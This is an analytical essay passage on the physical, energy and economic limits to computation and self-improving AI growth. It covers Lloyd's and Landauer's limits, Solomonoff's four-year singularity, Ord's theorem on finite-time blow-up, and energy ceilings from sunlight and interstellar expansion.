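Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, treat the first two, along with the Landauer limit, as constraints on any computation, biological or artificial. Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits differ only by a factor of four, but Lloyd notes that critics found errors in Bremermann's reasoning. Lloyd derives his limit from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with average energy *E* needs at least a time of *h*/(4*E*) to change into a state reliably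 distinguishable from its initial one.

Deriving Lloyd's limit on computing speed from this theorem requires more assumptions. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes theoretical systems whose computing speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. Ruling them out also requires the reasonable assumptions that there are limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

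No one could build a computer that comes close to Lloyd's limit, which assumes the computer uses all the energy in its kilogram of matter, including the energy of the mass itself. With its memory full, such a computer would be a ball of radiation at over 500 million degrees. It would hold about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, far below Bekenstein's limit, which only black holes reach. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

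Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant to real computers. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter stored one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, the kilogram would perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. This is about eleven orders of magnitude below his upper limit for a kilogram, and it still assumes control over nearly every atom.

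### How far are current chips from these limits?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Even if each of these counts as several thousand elementary operations, a one-kilogram device with this performance would be about 21 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and 32 below the ultimate limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes the inefficiency of conventional computers to the millions of electrons that each logic operation moves.

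Energy use is a more practical comparison. At 700 watts, the H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. According to *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026), the LX2 processor in the supercomputer that led the world ranking in June 2026 is specified at 60.3 trillion operations per second and 690 watts. That is about 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per joule, but these operations use 64-bit numbers, which need much more circuitry. If energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, the two chips are about equally efficient.

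Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient CMOS processors can become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. A bit has to withstand thermal noise, so a reliable switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and even a simple 4-bit operation involves at least 30 switches. Their central estimate is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. The estimate assumes that chips keep discarding their charge, so it doesn't apply to reversible computing.

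### How much room is left?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) combined estimates like these with others for software and chip production. They measured everything in effective compute, which treats halving the computation that software needs as equivalent to doubling the hardware.

| Source of growth | Room left, in factors of ten | What the estimate rests on |
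|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | judgment about how efficient learning can become |
| Chip technology of the current kind | about 2 | engineering estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| Chip technology near the Landauer limit | about 6 in total | physical limit, plus a guess at erasures per operation |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | available sunlight, plus a judgment about AI's share |
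| Chip production with the Sun's whole output | about 9 more | physical limit on the energy supply |

The software figure is the least certain, and none of the numbers behind it comes from a physical law. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10<sup>29</sup>. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore reduce the operations needed by five factors of ten. They added 4 to 12 more for better data and learning methods that surpass the brain's, then took the midpoint of the total range, 9 to 17.

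At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows a chip about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assumed ten erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10<sup>13</sup>. The physical limit applies only to erasures, so reversible computing could exceed this ceiling by erasing fewer bits per operation.

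The estimate for production on Earth assumes that AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power increases the energy supply about 3,000-fold. The increase in AI's share is a judgment about what societies would choose. The Sun's output is a physical limit for anyone who relies on sunlight, but capturing all of it would require structures that nobody knows how to build. Both production figures are based only on energy, so they don't show whether there would be enough material for the chips.

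The estimates add up to about 24 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth and 33 with the Sun's whole output. These sums are no more reliable than the software figure, which makes up more than half of the first and over a third of the second. They also measure computation, and ten times as much computation doesn't necessarily make a program ten times as capable.

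## Do limited resources limit the rate of growth?

By the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, better chips and more of them could still increase the amount of computation by about 11.5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth, or about 20.5 with the Sun's whole output. These figures concern how far growth could go, not how fast. A simple argument suggests that limited resources limit the speed too:

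1. To become more capable, a system needs more knowledge or more computation.
2. Knowledge and computation both require matter and energy.
3. A system can acquire matter and energy only at a finite rate.
4. Therefore, its capability can grow only at a finite rate.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a system can also make better use of the resources it already has. The programs in Tierra, for example, came to copy themselves several times as fast while taking up less memory. In general,

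capability = resources × capability per unit of resource.

If a system's capability per unit of resource doubles every month, its total capability also doubles every month, even if its resources stay fixed. Limited resources therefore limit growth only if capability per unit of resource also has a limit. Even then, total capability can grow faster than resources until capability per unit of resource reaches that limit.

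Acquiring resources at "a finite rate" also permits exponential growth. If a population of replicators doubles every day, the rate at which it acquires resources can double every day too and still be finite at every moment. The limit excludes only infinite growth in a finite time.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes two directions of growth. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers, until it is the best computer physics allows. In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of the same quality, until no accessible matter is left. The argument from limited resources applies only to outward explosions.

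### A ceiling is not a speed limit

Resources can limit the level that growth reaches, or its speed, or both. The standard model of a ceiling is logistic growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*),

where *A* is the level, *K* the ceiling and *k* the initial growth rate. While *A* is small, growth is almost exponential. It adds most per unit of time when *A* is half of *K*, then slows down and stops. The ceiling doesn't determine how long this takes. If *k* is ten times as large, the same curve runs its course in a tenth of the time.

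The imagined memory with room for 100 programs has a ceiling of this kind, and a faster processor would fill it sooner. Other rules for the memory would limit the speed instead:

| Rule | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Room for 100 programs in total | stops at 100 |
| Room for one more program every 50 rounds | linear, with no ceiling |
| At most one doubling every 50 rounds | exponential, with no ceiling |

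Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, applies a limit on speed to the knowledge of a whole civilization. Existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge, so without obstacles the rate of production would become infinite at a definite date. Dolgonosov expects shortages of energy, and the heat that energy use releases, to prevent this. In the simplest version of the model, the rate of knowledge production *v* follows

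d*v*/d*t* = *av*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *bv*),

where *a* is the strength of the feedback and *b* the drag from scarce resources. The rate levels off at 1/*b*. Knowledge then keeps growing forever, but by the same amount each year.

This result assumes that *b* is constant. If the civilization learns to produce more knowledge with the same energy, *b* falls and the limit rises. Dolgonosov allows for this in a more general version of the model, so the fixed limit is an assumption of the simple model, not a consequence of finite energy.

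Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, doubts that scarce resources constrain knowledge very strongly, because physics allows so much information storage. But the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and finding new ones may get harder as more become known. In that case knowledge would follow a logistic curve even if energy were plentiful.

### How feedback changes growth

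How fast a self-improving system grows depends on how much its present capability helps it improve further. A common model is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *A* is a measure of capability and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, present capability makes no difference to the rate of improvement. If *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate, and if *r* is 2, it quadruples the rate. The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1:

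| *r* | *A* at time *t* | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 1 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 1/2 | (1 + *t*/2)<sup>2</sup> | 0.83 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | e<sup>*t*</sup> | 0.69 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

When *r* is below 1, *A* never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that *A* becomes infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Replicators show the same three patterns, depending on how their copying rate changes with their numbers.

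Growth that fits such a curve well may not continue along it. World population grew faster than exponentially for much of the twentieth century. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model in which population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Growth has since slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion around 2100.

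Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how *r* could exceed 1 even with a fixed amount of hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient. Let *C* be the available computing power and *A* the amount of research labour that each unit of it provides, so that total labour is *CA*. In a standard economic model of research, efficiency then improves at the rate

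d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>.

Here *δ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If researchers duplicate one another's work, *λ* is below 1. When *C* is fixed, this is the growth law from the table, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and efficiency becomes infinite in finite time. The model has no upper limit on efficiency. Such a limit is the premise missing from the resource argument.

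Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, but *A* is finite at every moment. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the equation could describe a community of *A* researchers where each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number.

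### Solomonoff's four years

A well-known example of infinite growth in finite time goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then AI programs take over. The programs run on the computers they improve, so whenever the speed doubles, they need only half as long for the next doubling. The total time in years is

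2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

To see why, call the sum *S*. Removing the first term leaves *S* − 2. The remaining terms are also half of the original ones, so they add up to *S*/2. If *S* − 2 = *S*/2, then *S* is 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 |
| 5th | 46 days | 32 |
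| 10th | 1.4 days | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million |
| 30th | 0.1 seconds | about 1 billion |

The twentieth doubling would require the programs to design, manufacture and install new chips within two minutes. Faster thinking can shorten the design work, but it doesn't make chemical reactions or deliveries a million times as fast.

Solomonoff's equations, which Sandberg reproduces, also include spending. Money buys computing power, computing power adds AI researchers, and more researchers make computing power cheaper. With human researchers alone, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. If the first year's budget buys as much AI labour as the whole human research community provides, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after a little over 21.

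If the price of computing power can fall without end, limited money delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. The price can't fall forever once each unit of computing needs a minimum amount of energy or material.

### Ord's theorem

Ord's main result concerns growth in separate rounds, each of which takes some time. Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the generation time of round *n*, and *G*<sub>*n*</sub> the capability gained in it. Capability becomes infinite in finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

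- The generation times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite number.
- The gains *G*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>2</sub> + *G*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to more than any finite number.

The proof has three cases. If the times have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit, infinitely many rounds take place within that total time, and capability passes every level. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that sum, however many rounds there are.

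| Generation times in years | Gain per round | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | capability doubles | yes, after 4 years |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | yes, after 4 years |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | no, the total gain is 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | capability doubles | no, the times have no finite sum |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | capability doubles | no, the times have no finite sum |

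Solomonoff's example explodes because its generation times shrink fast enough. Adding one unit per round instead of doubling would have the same result. If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, and so on, their total time would eventually exceed any number of years. About 12,000 rounds would fit in the first ten years and many more in each further year, but infinitely many would never fit in a finite time.

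A minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If each generation takes at least a day, at most about 3,650 generations fit into ten years, whatever each one achieves. Self-replicating programs have such a minimum on any given computer, because a program can't copy itself faster than the computer can copy one instruction.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of the present capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. The growth factor increases each round, but capability is finite in every year. The continuous version of this rule, with *r* = 2 in the growth law, reaches infinity after one year. Continuous equations reach infinity too easily because they assume that every improvement starts to help immediately.

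Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology may take decades to design, and better training for an AI model may take months. An AI system can rewrite the code around a model within seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model stays the same.

If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential once generation times reach their minimum. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take almost four years. Speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. With this minimum, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows far faster than any economy has. Ord expects this exponential growth to level off later as it approaches a ceiling.

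However, a measure of capability can become infinite without infinite resources, simply because a program has mastered a limited task. For example, a program's capability at tic-tac-toe can be measured by the average number of games it plays per loss. A program that avoids defeat in 99% of games scores 100, and one that avoids it in 99.9% scores 1,000. A program that never loses has an infinite score, yet it fits on any small computer. Ord makes the same point about the average time between failures.

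### Forty-four doublings to the Sun

Steady exponential growth in humanity's energy use would reach a ceiling, the Sun's whole output, in about 1,030 years at 3% a year, or about 220 years at 15%. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is about 2<sup>44</sup> times as much, so energy use can double 44 times before it equals the Sun's output. Each doubling takes 23.4 years at 3% growth and about five years at 15%.

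Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate the same kind of date for several limits. They use continuous growth rates, which compound slightly faster, so their times are a little shorter:

| Limit | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 302 | 60 |
| Waste heat from non-solar energy brings the Earth to 100 °C | 333 | 67 |
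| Fusion has used up the deuterium in the oceans | 680 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 204 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could supply the world's present energy use for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew 3% a year, the supply would last less than 700 years, because each doubling period uses about as much energy as all the earlier ones together. Even very large errors in such estimates make little difference to how long growth can continue. A million times as much energy would allow only 20 more doublings, or about 100 more years at 15% annual growth. A millionfold gain in the energy efficiency of computers would also allow only 20 more doublings of computation.

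Waste heat would become a problem long before it boiled the oceans. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by roughly 0.7 °C. Producing that much heat would take about 60 times present energy use, a level we would reach in about 140 years at 3% annual growth and about 30 years at 15%. Energy from solar panels adds less heat, since much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway.

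The dates for 15% growth are too early as forecasts, because Nachtrieb and Smith take this rate from the recent growth of AI's electricity use and apply it to all the energy humanity uses. They estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. From that level, AI would need about 40 years of 15% growth to match present world energy use. Davidson and colleagues put AI's share lower, at 0.1 to 0.3%, because only 10 to 20% of data centre capacity runs AI. Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons growth might slow first, such as higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data. Their calculation is better evidence that 15% growth can't last for centuries than that it will last for decades.

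### Beyond one star

A civilization that uses the Sun's whole output can grow further only by reaching other stars, and the speed of light then sets a limit. If it expands in all directions at light speed *c*, the volume it has reached after *t* years is

*V* = 4π*c*<sup>3</sup>*t*<sup>3</sup>/3.

If stars are evenly spread, the available energy also grows with the cube of time. This is a limit on speed without a ceiling, but it is much stricter than exponential growth. The growth rate is 3/*t* per year, so it falls as time passes:

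| Years of expansion | Growth per year | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when exponential growth would require faster-than-light travel. At 3% a year, this happens when the civilization's territory reaches a radius of 100 light-years, about 320 years after it first uses the Sun's whole output. At 15%, it happens at 20 light-years, about 30 years after reaching that output. Cubic growth is an upper limit, since spacecraft travel more slowly than light. The disc of our galaxy is about a thousand light-years thick, so an expanding sphere would eventually run out of stars above and below.

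Distance also slows a program that has to act as a single system. A question sent to a computer 20 light-years away takes at least 40 years to answer. Distant computers can work on separate tasks in the meantime, but they can't help with anything urgent.

### Are the limits close enough to matter?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI that can replace most human labour would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They consider it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent such growth this century. By their estimate, physics would allow 10<sup>40</sup> operations a year on Earth alone. If a human brain performs about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year, that is enough to simulate 10<sup>17</sup> workers, about ten million times the present world population.

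This shows that resource limits are too high to prevent such growth from starting, but it doesn't show that the growth could continue for long. If energy use grew at 30% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. At 30% a year, that expansion would take less than 18 years. Output could grow for longer if each unit of land and energy produced more, so the dispute again depends on efficiency.

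Scarce resources can also slow growth well before they run out. In one of the models that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth accelerates if doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, raises output by more than about 60%. The threshold is below 100% because improving technology also speeds up growth. If land or energy is scarce, doubling the machines and workers may raise output by less than the threshold, and growth then stops accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu think such bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but don't rule it out. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

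How soon growth could reach the limits also depends on how quickly factories and power plants can produce more of themselves. American manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their buildings and equipment are worth. If all of this went into new factories, capacity would double in about two years. That is optimistic, because new factories also need mines, power lines and materials from elsewhere, but cheap AI labour might speed up the work. Populations of living things can double much faster. In good conditions, rats double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

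Energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If it grows in step with industrial capacity, and capacity doubles every two years, that would take 26 years. Experience would probably make later doublings quicker. Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, giving times of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1/2 years and so on. These add up to 12 years, so by Ord's theorem production would become infinite by then if nothing interfered. But the first 13 doublings take 11.4 years, so in this example the limit on sunlight would stop growth about seven months before that point, while hardly slowing it beforehand.

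Thorstad expects growth to slow for other reasons, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18. The industry kept up the pace only by investing far more labour and money. AIs doing research would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. In the growth law, this means a larger *β* and therefore a smaller *r*.

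Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine tenths of the work in a process becomes arbitrarily fast but the rest stays at the same speed, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to Solomonoff's series, which requires every part of chip development to speed up together. It is a weaker objection to a temporary acceleration, because a tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress in a year.

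Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess programs. But Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so if a program gains 100 points a year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether progress in chess is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends less on the scale, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment.

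METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI research can speed up despite diminishing returns. But Thorstad doubts that acceleration can continue while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, and one doubling of the pace can't settle that. Ord warns that short-term measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how growth behaves at every later level.

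Hutter questions whether faster computing would amount to greater intelligence. If a simulated society and its whole environment run twice as fast, its members notice no change. If only the members speed up, they have more time to think before each decision but no more information, so the benefit of further thinking may eventually run out. In tic-tac-toe it runs out almost immediately, because perfect play takes very little computation. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes so much computation that play can keep improving for a very long time as machines get faster.

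Faster computing is a gain in capability even if it doesn't let a program do anything new. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a literal singularity. But present computers are so far from the physical limits that, in his view, turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a singularity.
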